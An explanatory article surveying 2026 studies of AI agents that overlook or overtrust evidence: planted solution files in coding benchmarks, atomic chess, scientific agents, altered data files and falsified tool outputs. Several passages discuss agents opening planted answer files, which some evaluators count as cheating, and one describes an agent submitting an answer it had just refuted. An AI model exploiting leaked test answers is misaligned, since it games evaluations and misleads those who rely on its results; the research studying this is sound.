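An agent "discovers" the solution when one of its commands brings it into the context. On the two coding benchmarks, this can mean that the agent has seen the file's name in a list of files but has not read the file. The agent "interacts" with the solution when it issues a command that contains the file's name or calls the solution command. Opening the file therefore counts as interacting even if the agent doesn't use what it reads, and deleting the file would also count.

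Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so each agent attempted each task ten times. If it used the solution in *c* of *n* runs, the estimated probability that it would use it at least once in *k* runs is:

interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices in which the agent never used the solution. Engländer and colleagues average the result over all tasks. They calculate discovery@k, the rate for seeing the solution, and pass@k, the rate for completing the task, in the same way.

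Suppose an agent used the solution in 4 of its 10 runs. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 15 include only runs in which it ignored the solution, so interaction@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 67 percent. For a single run, the formula gives 4/10, or 40 percent. Treating that 40 percent as the exact probability would give 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent, for two runs. The formula corrects for this simpler method's results being slightly too low on average.

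### How often the agents used it

The table gives results in percent for two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, and for a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers trained on command-line tasks. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Benchmark and model | Saw the solution in a run | Used it in a run | Used it at least once in ten runs | Used it when they saw it |
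|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 82.5 | 46 |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 80.0 | 63 |
| Terminal-Bench, Command A | 79.7 | 50.3 | 92.9 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 67.4 | 18 |
| SWE-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 32.2 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench, Command A | 93.9 | 14.8 | 65.0 | 16 |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 1 |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
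| AppWorld, Command A | 90.8 | 6.3 | 41.5 | 7 |

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the description of the command in 556 of 570 runs (97.54 percent) and called it in 3 (0.53 percent). Engländer and colleagues write that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and Command A used the solution in almost two-thirds of the runs in which they saw it.

The solutions improved task success less than one might expect. gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 44.5 to 55.9 percent on Terminal-Bench, from 40.5 to 43.1 percent on AppWorld, and from 45.9 to 46.9 percent on SWE-Bench. Engländer and colleagues link the size of the gain to how often the agent used the solution, but this holds only for Terminal-Bench. On AppWorld, the agent used the solution in three of 570 runs, which can add at most about half a percentage point, so most of the 2.6-point gain must be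 noise. On SWE-Bench, it used the solution in 17.4 percent of runs, but its success rate rose by only one point. It may have opened the file mostly on tasks it would have solved anyway, or read the solution without applying it.

### Tools, reasoning and instructions

The file's name made little difference. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used a file called SOLUTION.sh in 8.4 percent of runs and one called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0 percent. On Terminal-Bench, it opened the solution just as often when the file was called README.md.

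Agents can do everything from the command line, including editing files, but giving them a dedicated file editor as well lowered the rate. The table compares agents with and without the editor on SWE-Bench, when the solution was in place, for two scaffolds, Terminus and SWE-agent. The version of Command A used here was trained on software repairs.

| Model and scaffold | Used the solution, command line only | Used the solution, with editor | Completed the task, command line only | Completed the task, with editor |
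|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4% | 11.3% | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 48.6% |
| Command A, Terminus | 21.5% | 19.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 11.1% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 35.2% |

Agents that opened the solution typically did so early in the run, at step 18 with the editor and step 15 without it, so the editor did more than delay the discovery. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that an agent with an editor starts editing at once, while an agent with only a command line has to look around first. This round of Command A's training did not include the editor, so any such habit must come from an earlier stage.

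The editor is also a counterexample to one of the paper's main claims, which is that the setups making agents most curious also give the best results on the unmodified benchmarks. Agents with the editor used the solution less but completed more tasks, and they did better on the original SWE-Bench, which had no planted solutions.

gpt-oss-120b used the solutions more often on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench when it reasoned for longer. On Terminal-Bench, the share of runs in which it used a solution it had seen rose from 17.65 percent at low reasoning effort to 36.68 percent at medium and 45.69 percent at high. On SWE-Bench, the share of all runs in which it used the solution rose from 0.8 to 17.4 percent. Longer reasoning made little difference on AppWorld, where the agent never called the solution command at low or medium effort.

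Prompts that encouraged exploration made agents use the solution more often. With a basic prompt on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 23.1 percent of runs. Telling the agent to explore its environment first raised this to 29.3 percent, and adding "Be curious" raised it to 30.1 percent. The most effective prompt was an instruction to investigate every discovered file before starting the task, which brought the rate to 37.1 percent. The same prompt raised success on the original Terminal-Bench from 40.0 to 44.5 percent. All the Terminal-Bench results in the first table come from this prompt, so the agents there that saw the file but didn't open it were also disobeying an instruction.

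The researchers also made the solution harder to use. Splitting it across two files had no effect, but when they encrypted it and left instructions for decrypting it, use fell to 19.6 percent. The success rate fell to 37.9 percent, below the 44.5 percent with no planted solution, so the encrypted file may have distracted the agent from the task.

### Training on a narrow set of tasks

To study the effect of training, Engländer and colleagues trained separate copies of Command A on command-line tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, on AppWorld tasks, and on software repairs. They had gpt-oss-120b attempt each training task five times and kept only the shortest successful run as a training example. Keeping only the shortest runs may discourage detours such as opening an unexpected file.

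The AppWorld training was the narrowest, since only about 5 percent of Terminal-Bench's tasks resemble AppWorld's. On AppWorld, the copy trained this way completed 44.2 percent of tasks in a single run, compared with 34.5 percent for the copy trained on command-line tasks. But the AppWorld copy called the solution command at least once in ten runs on only 26.9 percent of tasks, compared with 41.5 percent for the command-line copy. When both had ten attempts at each task, the AppWorld copy completed about 66 percent of tasks at least once, and the command-line copy completed 69 percent. Engländer and colleagues conclude that narrow training makes an agent try fewer different approaches.

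On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, the narrower training on AppWorld seems to have made the agent look around less, without making it more likely to ignore a solution it saw. The AppWorld copy used the solution in 40.8 percent of runs, compared with 50.3 percent for the command-line copy, but it also saw the solution less often. In the runs where they saw it, both copies used it about 63 percent of the time.

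Training on the same kind of task as the test doesn't always reduce curiosity either. On SWE-Bench, the copy trained on software repairs used the solution in 21.5 percent of runs, and the copy trained on command-line tasks used it in 14.8 percent.

Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents learn from their training examples to look for particular information and act on it, because the environment in a successful run rarely contradicts the plan. They tried selecting training runs that began with curious first steps, removing files partway through a run and later restoring them, and inserting misleading steps from which the agent had to recover. None of these remedies made agents use the solution more often.

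### Should an agent decline a planted answer?

An agent that ignores solution.sh might be declining to cheat. Evaluators do worry about agents that read leaked answers. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, treats solution files left in a test environment as contamination, and discovered that agents in one of its own evaluations had found an answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

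The same action can count as a success in one study and a failure in another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted solutions and tests in a newer version of Terminal-Bench and counted reading them as cheating. When given no warning, the five models it tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the planted files in 23 to 48 percent of runs. A general request to avoid unintended shortcuts roughly halved the rate for four of the models.

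Engländer and colleagues reply that their agents failed to notice the solution rather than choosing not to use it. For the runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 saw the solution but did not use it, they had GLM-4.7 read the agent's reasoning and actions in the three turns after each sighting. GLM-4.7 sorted these runs into five groups, shown here in percent.

| What the agent did | gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b, SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7, AppWorld | GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench |
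|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned it | 50.0 | 78.3 | 96.8 | 75.7 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| Mentioned it, made no plan to use it | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0.8 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Suspected a trap | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Preferred its own approach | 4.9 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Planned to use it but did not | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros for suspicion don't rule out deliberate refusal, because an agent can trust a solution and still decline to read it. The table has no row for agents that thought reading the solution would be cheating. They would probably be counted among those that preferred their own approach, who account for at most 4.9 percent, so explicit refusals were rare but did occur.

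The reply is weakest for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. Engländer and colleagues write that the agents' reasoning does not mention the solution, but that was true of only half of this model's runs there. In another 44.6 percent, the model mentioned the solution and gave no reason for not opening it, so it may have been reluctant without saying so. GLM-4.7 also judged its own runs in half of the table, although the researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in each.

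They also tested whether gpt-oss-120b could use the solution if something drew its attention to it.

| Terminal-Bench condition | Used the file | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Solution file in the folder | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| The same, with a message on discovery asking the agent to reflect | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| No file, solution written into the agent's first reasoning step | – | 61.7% |
| No file, solution written into the task prompt | – | 76.3% |
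| Solution file in the folder, prompt tells the agent to run it | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The last two rows show that the agent could follow a solution, but they don't resolve the objection, because a user who provides a solution also gives permission to use it. The reflection message is better evidence. It prompted the agent only to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task, and it raised use by 16 points. The agent seems to have been willing to use the file in at least those runs.

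Two other facts count against the idea that the agent deliberately left the solution unopened. On most Terminal-Bench tasks, gpt-oss-120b opened the solution in some of its ten runs and not in others, whereas an agent avoiding it on principle should do so fairly consistently. The prompt had also told it to investigate every file, so a well-behaved agent would have opened the solution.

Together, these findings are enough to reject restraint as the main explanation. On AppWorld and SWE-Bench, the agents mostly behaved like the shopping agent that reads the 58-dollar price and carries on as if it had never appeared. The findings don't show that the agents should have used the solution, especially on those two benchmarks, where the prompt did not require them to open every file. An agent can investigate a solution it finds, tell the user about it, and still not rely on it. In one of Roth and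 colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the reference solution, told the user so, and offered to redo the task without it. The prompts in Engländer and colleagues' study gave the agent little opportunity to do this, because they required it to write only "DONE" at the end.

Engländer and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, its predecessor GLM-4.5 and their own versions of Command A, and none of the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer models that Roth and colleagues tested opened planted files fairly often, but the researchers did not record how often the models saw the files and left them closed.

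### An unopened report with no planted answer

A test can avoid the question of cheating by using an ordinary tool output as the ignored file. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required running PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator. The simulator writes its results to a report, and an agent can also have it write selected values to a second file, which shows more digits.

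The scaffold either placed the report directly in the context or supplied only a table of contents and let the agent open the sections it wanted. With only the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42 to 60 percent of runs, though they usually read the file they had defined themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in about 10 percent of runs.

One question was about the acidity of a solution, and the options included 2.750 and 2.751. The report contained the correct value, 2.751, but GPT-5.1 never opened it. Instead, it read 2.75065 in its own file and truncated it to 2.750 rather than rounding. GPT-5.2 chose the truncated value in 26 of the 35 runs where this problem arose, and Sonnet did so in 1 of 35.

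This is a milder failure than ignoring a solution, because the agents did read a correct result, but it still lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation, then continued the same run with either the report or the table of contents in its context. It answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly with the report and 61.8 percent with the table of contents. GPT-5.4 often skipped the report but showed no overall loss in accuracy.

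Telling the agents to round correctly did not help. Telling them to answer from the report reduced the share of unopened reports to less than 2 percent, and they answered correctly about 99 percent of the time when they had seen the right value. On Terminal-Bench, the instruction to investigate every file had a much weaker effect. Naming the right file works better, but the developer has to know in advance which observation will matter.

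### Atomic chess

Agents can also fail to act on a rule that they have read and understood. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, presented at ICML 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a chess variant in which each capture also blows up the pieces around it. A capture that wins a knight in ordinary chess can therefore destroy the player's own queen on an adjacent square. Both games use the same move notation, so a model can easily fall back on what it learned about ordinary chess.

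The researchers selected 200 positions in which the best move under ordinary chess rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules, and stated the atomic rule in the system prompt. On average, the chosen moves reduced the player's chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times more under atomic rules than under ordinary rules in the same positions.

The models made some use of the rule. Co and Konuganti report in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* that performance collapsed when they removed the rule from the prompt, and that more reasoning narrowed the gap without closing it. The gap did not appear in positions that they had not selected for a conflict between the two games, so its size also depends on the choice of positions. Some of the gap may exist because the models know atomic chess less well.

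In a pattern that Co and Konuganti call "unpropagated refutation", the model works out that a move is bad under atomic rules and then plays it anyway. Lack of practice does not explain this. The shopping agent makes the same mistake when it writes that the grinder is over the limit and then orders it. Co and Konuganti found the pattern by reading the models' reasoning, which shows that it happens but not how much of the extra loss it causes.

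## Scientific agents that gather evidence and do not use it

A scientific agent runs experiments to find something out, so it should have every reason to use the results. In April 2026, N. M. Anoop Krishnan of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, Kevin Jablonka of Friedrich Schiller University Jena and their colleagues reported that agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the runs they analysed. Krishnan is quoted in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* as saying that an agent "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence clearly counts against it.

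The team ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or training a model to predict a material's properties. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify an unknown molecule from its spectra, or to work out which metals a solution contains by adding reagents and watching for colour changes. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b, and the team ran each model in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning between actions. The other scaffold is plainer and only passes tool calls back and forth.

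### Turning a trace into a graph

A trace is the full record of what an agent wrote and received during a run. The team took a sample of ReAct traces and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in each:

- hypothesis: a claim that the agent could still revise
- test: an action that seeks new information
- evidence: a tool's reply
- judgment: the agent's interpretation of a result
- commitment: an answer that the agent holds to without full support

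Claude then drew arrows between the steps, with a quotation from the trace to support each one. A test "observes" evidence, evidence "informs" a judgment or "contradicts" a hypothesis, and a hypothesis "updates to" a revised one. Evidence non-uptake means that the agent collected a piece of evidence and never used it. On the graph, this is an evidence step *e* with no "informs" arrow leading out of it:

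non-uptake in a trace ⇔ there is an *e* such that *e* → *x* holds for no later step *x*

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its spectra. It asked a tool for structures with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and received 20, including the correct one. The agent wrote that it could see several candidates on the list, but then made a side calculation. It then wrote that it was looking back at the list, but simulated the spectrum of methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which can't have been on the list because it has 16 carbon atoms instead of 18. The agent kept guessing structures one by one. Because it had mentioned the list twice, a search for mentions of the list would have missed the failure.

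In another trace, the same model compared its favoured structure with the experimental data and found that it predicted six hydrogen atoms where the data showed three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, reasoning that simulations can contain errors. Models playing atomic chess show the same pattern when they refute a move and then play it.

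The table shows how many traces, in percent, contained each pattern.

| Pattern | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| A hypothesis revised after a refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |

The figures for individual models may be unreliable, because the text of the team's appendix gives different ones. For example, the appendix text gives Claude's rate of revision after refutation as 4 percent, but its table gives 41 percent.

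The failures outnumbered the good habits in every domain, and making the problems larger did not change the balance. Agents most often left evidence unused in the routine workflows.

### What the 68 percent measures

As Science News notes, the measure counts every trace in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that ignores one of 20 results therefore counts the same as one that ignores all 20, and agents that collect more evidence have more chances to fail. If an agent independently has a 5 percent chance of ignoring each result, its chance of ignoring at least one is 23 percent with 5 results (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64 percent with 20. Claude made more tool calls than the other two models and revised its hypotheses most often after a refutation, so its high rate of traces with ignored evidence may partly reflect more thorough work.

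The labelling rules may also inflate the rate, because they count every reply from a tool as evidence, apparently including messages that a file has been saved. Routine workflows produce many such messages, and an agent loses nothing by drawing no conclusions from them. The agents scored close to the maximum in these workflows, which suggests that failing to use evidence there was mostly harmless. The team replies that when an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring evidence, nobody knows how reliable it will be on a new problem. That concern is fair for the spectroscopy tasks, but less so for messages about saved files.

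Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces and was also one of the three models that produced them. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with the model on 95.7 percent of labels and arrows, and with each other on 92.6 percent. But these checks seem to cover only the labels and arrows that the model produced, whereas non-uptake depends on arrows that are absent. The model was instructed to leave out an arrow when it was unsure, and each missing arrow can make evidence look unused. It also read the traces in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could miss a result that the agent used much later.

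An agent can also use a result without writing about it, or write about reasoning that it did not do. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares the second case to a trainer on the phone who hears a client grunt and can't tell whether the client did any crunches. The team's graphs do not directly address this problem. The isopropyl case is more convincing than an arrow missing from a graph, because the agent stated the contradiction and then ignored it in its final answer.

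One of the models tested, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model, a type trained on step-by-step solutions. It left evidence unused least often, but it also revised its hypotheses least often. Science News nonetheless says that it remains to be seen how reasoning models would do on this test.

### Better scaffolds and a head start

In the team's statistical analysis, the choice of model accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variance and the choice of scaffold for 1.5 percent. The team concludes that work on scaffolds alone can't fix the problem. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the team tested only two simple scaffolds. Neither plans ahead, summarises results or has a second agent check the first.

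The paper also tested replaying part of an earlier run on the same task, including its tool calls, and letting the agent continue from there. In routine workflows, the first one or two steps of a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. When agents had to identify molecules or metals, early steps hardly helped, and success rose sharply only when the agent received all but the last step or two. By then, most of the reasoning was already in its context. A nearly complete failed run lowered the success rate on these identification tasks to 12 percent or less. The agents relied heavily on the reasoning in their history, even when evidence in the same history should have made them doubt it.

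Agents do sometimes correct themselves. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a later experiment in which agents ran studies, posted them to a shared server and reviewed each other's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before the work was published, making 32 corrections in all. The count doesn't show how many other claims needed correcting.

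### Changing the data instead of reading the trace

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether an agent's answers depend on evidence without having to interpret what it writes. They first proved that no assessment of a single run can show whether the answer depends on the evidence. Two agents could run the same code on the same file, write the same reasoning and give the same answer, even though only one of them would have changed its answer if the file had supported a different one. Their traces would be identical, so the only way to tell them apart is to change the file.

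Zhang and Li used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. They made three kinds of edits to each data file:

1. A neutral edit shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which left the evidence intact.
2. A withdrawal removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting a gene.
3. A reversal made the data support another option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

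For each question, they chose a statistic in advance and recalculated it on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. The agents received the same prompt each time and had no access to the web.

Neutral edits changed the answers no more often than running an agent twice on the original file. After a reversal, agents built on three Claude models followed the new evidence in 61 percent of runs and kept the old answer in 30 percent. Zhang and Li combine the tests into a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy. Let *a* be the agent's answer to the original data *E*, the withdrawn data *W* or the reversed data *R*, let *k* be the correct answer and *k′* the one that the reversed data support:

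G = P[ a(E) = k, and a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent reports missing evidence, and a(R) = k′ ]

The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Correct with original data | Correct with no data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
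| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

The models could answer most of the questions from memory, so a correct answer was weak evidence that they had used the data. Haiku could answer the fewest questions from memory and followed the reversed data most often. With only 18 questions, the differences between models are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Opus's 59 percent runs from 39 to 80 percent.

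One question was which gene "was used to identify" endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the file, Opus noted that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". When they swapped its values with those of PAX7, which marks muscle stem cells, the answer changed to PAX7 in 5 of 16 runs and stayed PECAM1 in the other 11.

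Keeping PECAM1 is defensible. The question asks what a study did, and a biologist who saw PAX7 active in blood vessels would suspect a labelling error before a discovery. In another reversal, the data showed the gene for rhodopsin, the pigment of the eye's rod cells, as most active in cone cells. Sonnet answered "rods" and explained that the column looked mislabelled. The researchers had moved the values, so Sonnet was right, but the test counts its answer as a failure to follow the evidence.

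Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. When a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, agents still followed it in only 67 percent of runs. So justified suspicion explains some of the kept answers but probably not most.

Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks to test whether the agents could analyse the data. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87 to 27 percent, which is close to guessing. With data, it fell only from 94 to 91 percent. The share of runs that followed a reversal rose from 58 to 93 percent. This suggests that the agents could read the evidence, but what they remembered about the genes seems to have kept them from acting on it. The codes also removed the agents' best reason to suspect an error, so the increase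 in followed reversals includes cases in which doubt would have been sensible.

After a withdrawal, the answer format was part of the reason agents kept their original answer. In 35 percent of these runs, agents reported that the data could not answer the question, but in 84 percent of those cases they still gave the original answer because the format required a choice. When the researchers added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", agents chose it in 57 percent of withdrawal runs and never with the original data. The option made less difference after a reversal, where agents kept the original answer in about a fifth of runs.

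### When an answer should survive

An agent that drops its answer whenever it loses a piece of evidence also makes mistakes, because other evidence may still support the answer. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters for this problem. In their simplest task, the rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. The model chooses candidate B, who has priority, and the user then withdraws that priority. If B also has the highest score, B is still the right choice.

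The models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they switched correctly in 93.1 percent of the cases that required a new answer, but kept the right answer in only 46.7 percent of the cases where it still held. Asking for brief reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5 percent. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped less, with an average gain of about 3 percentage points across four sets of tasks.

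These models gave up answers too easily, while the models in Zhang and Li's study held on to theirs. The models differ in size, but differences between the tasks could also explain the contrast. Candidate B was invented, so the models had no prior knowledge of it, and the user explicitly announced the withdrawal. PECAM1 appears in many biology texts, and the agent had to discover for itself that the gene was missing. To interpret how often agents revise their conclusions, such as the 26 percent in Krishnan and Jablonka's study, we therefore also need to know how often they should have revised them.

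### Making the agent record its beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose a scaffold that requires an agent to say what each result does to its hypotheses. In their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent enters every hypothesis in a registry with a belief P(H), its estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true. It can change that number only by attaching a piece of evidence and giving a reason. For a computation or an analysis, it must also certify that the result is trustworthy. The software enforces two thresholds:

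- supported: P(H) ≥ 0.8
- refuted: P(H) ≤ 0.2

The agent can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further, but it has to explain why. The registry keeps every change, so a person can later trace how the agent reached its conclusion.

In the tests, agents investigated which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces predicts for various compounds, and why. In one run, the agent proposed that an electronic effect explained the pattern and assigned this hypothesis a belief of 0.50. The evidence lowered the belief to 0.14, and the agent marked the hypothesis as refuted. It then proposed a refined version with a belief of 0.58, which fell to 0.18.

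Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with an agent that makes and revises plans, running each three times with GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83 percent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, a belief update followed evidence 78 percent of the time. Some of this difference arises because only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs, so the planning agent may have changed its mind without stating a probability. The researchers did not measure whether the protocol made the conclusions more accurate.

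The protocol records that a belief changed, but the agent decides how much to change it and whether its own evidence is valid. It could attach a result, write a plausible reason and change the hypothesis's rating only slightly. No hypothesis that started with a rating above 0.7 ended up refuted. The researchers point out that these hypotheses may have deserved their high ratings, or that the agent may not have tested them hard enough.

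Weaker models benefited less from the protocol. GPT-5.5 settled every hypothesis it proposed, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36 percent open on average. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses. The protocol did not prevent this failure, although it made the failure easy to see.

Running the protocol on data like Zhang and Li's reversed files would be a more demanding test, because the correct direction of each belief change would be known in advance. The registry would then show whether the agent had changed its belief in that direction or had recorded the evidence and kept its old view.

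## Agents that adopt false results from their tools

Zhang and Li altered the data behind a question and counted it as a failure when agents kept their old answers. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what tools returned and counted it as a failure when agents believed it. They tested 14 models with three tools:

- a web search tool, on 418 factual questions
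- a sub-agent, which is a second language model that summarises a document for the agent, on 45 research papers and novels
- a code executor, which runs programs the agent writes, on 300 arithmetic problems

Another model rewrote the search tool's results so that every relevant passage gave the same false answer. For a question about who the German chancellor was, the plausible version named Olaf Scholz, who had already left office. An unrelated version gave "11", the correct answer to a different question, and an invented version gave "Teslan Fengrave". Invented dates and numbers were absurd, such as the year 54543 instead of 1971.

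The altered summaries either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones. One stated that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on convolution instead of attention. For the code executor, software multiplied or divided every number *o* in the output by a fixed factor, and reversed the sign for half of the problems:

o′ = ± o · (1 + p/100)^±1

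Plausible errors used values of *p* from 1 to 100, and large errors used values from 101 to 10,000. With *p* at 10, a correct result of 491 would become 540.1, 446.4, or the negative of either.

### Telling over-reliance from reasonable trust

An agent that repeats a false search result may have behaved sensibly, because search tools exist to supply facts that the model lacks. Yang and colleagues therefore use two measures. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent puts the false content into its final answer:

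A = P(answer uses the false content | the tool returned it)

The override rate is the same share among questions that the model can answer without the tool, meaning that it gets them right in at least two of three attempts:

O = P(answer uses the false content | the tool returned it, the model is right unaided)

Suppose two agents each receive false results for 100 questions, 50 of which they could have answered correctly without the tool. Agent A adopts the false result for 5 of those 50 questions and 45 of the others. Agent B adopts it for 25 of each. Both agents have an adoption rate of 50 percent, but the override rate, which counts only the questions an agent could have answered correctly, is 10 percent for A and 50 percent for B.

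The table gives averages over the 14 models, in percent.

| Tool and alteration | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible answer | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Search, invented or absurd answer | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Search, unrelated answer | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Sub-agent, claim replaced | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent, claim added | 27.3 | 19.9 |
| Code executor, plausible error | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Code executor, large error | 24.5 | 22.7 |

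All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading false search results, several named Albert II, a monkey whose rocket flight never reached orbit. Being able to do a calculation also gave the models little protection. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6 percent of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet adopted plausible false results for 60.2 percent of those it could solve. Resistance to one tool's false results didn't carry over to another's. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9 percent of the plausible false calculations but 67.7 percent of the plausible false search answers.

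Yang and colleagues then gave four stronger models 90 of the search questions, with plausible false answers and one run each.

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models gave up more than a third of their correct answers, compared with the 14-model average of 56.4 percent. The sample is small, and the 95 percent interval for Sonnet's override rate is 14 to 55 percent.

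The override rate also includes cases where an agent gave up a lucky guess rather than something it knew. In a further test, agents used a sub-agent's reading report to answer multiple-choice questions about long documents they had not read themselves, and the override rate reached 91.9 percent. Unaided, they got 40 percent right, and random guessing among the four options would get about 25 percent, so many of the correct answers they gave up were probably guesses.

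### Should an agent believe pages that all agree?

The search test gave the agents little reason to doubt the false results. All the relevant passages agreed, they appeared under the addresses of real websites, and further searches returned the same claim. A careful person might well have believed them. Accepting the results was defensible even for some questions the model could answer correctly without searching, such as who is chancellor, because its training data can't show whether a later election has changed the answer.

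False tool results overrode agents' answers almost as often for facts that never change (53.9 percent) as for fast-changing ones (56.1 percent), so the possibility that an answer is out of date doesn't fully explain why agents adopt false results. Wallat and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that accepted false birthplaces.

"11" is not a plausible name for a chancellor, no matter how many web pages give it as the answer. Agents rejected most unrelated answers, so they apply some check, but they still replaced correct answers with unrelated ones in 6.6 percent of cases. The figure for invented answers is harder to interpret because an unfamiliar name could belong to someone who took office after the model's training, although an invented year such as 54543 could not be right.

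Arithmetic doesn't change over time, but when a model's answer differs slightly from the code's, the model is usually wrong, as in the 491 case. Agents did notice some obvious errors. They adopted 56.3 percent of plausible false results that kept the correct sign, but 14.7 percent of those that reversed it. They also adopted 13.0 percent of false results for addition, compared with 57.1 percent for logarithms, which are harder to check. But they still adopted about a quarter of the large errors, each more than double or less than half the true value. A rough estimate would have exposed most of these.

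Six of the models also received the arithmetic results as a statement from the user. They adopted the false number in 1.8 percent of cases, compared with 40.2 percent when it came from the tool. When the user's number was correct, their accuracy was about 97 percent, compared with the 86 percent they averaged unaided. The models could therefore tell correct numbers from false ones when a user supplied them.

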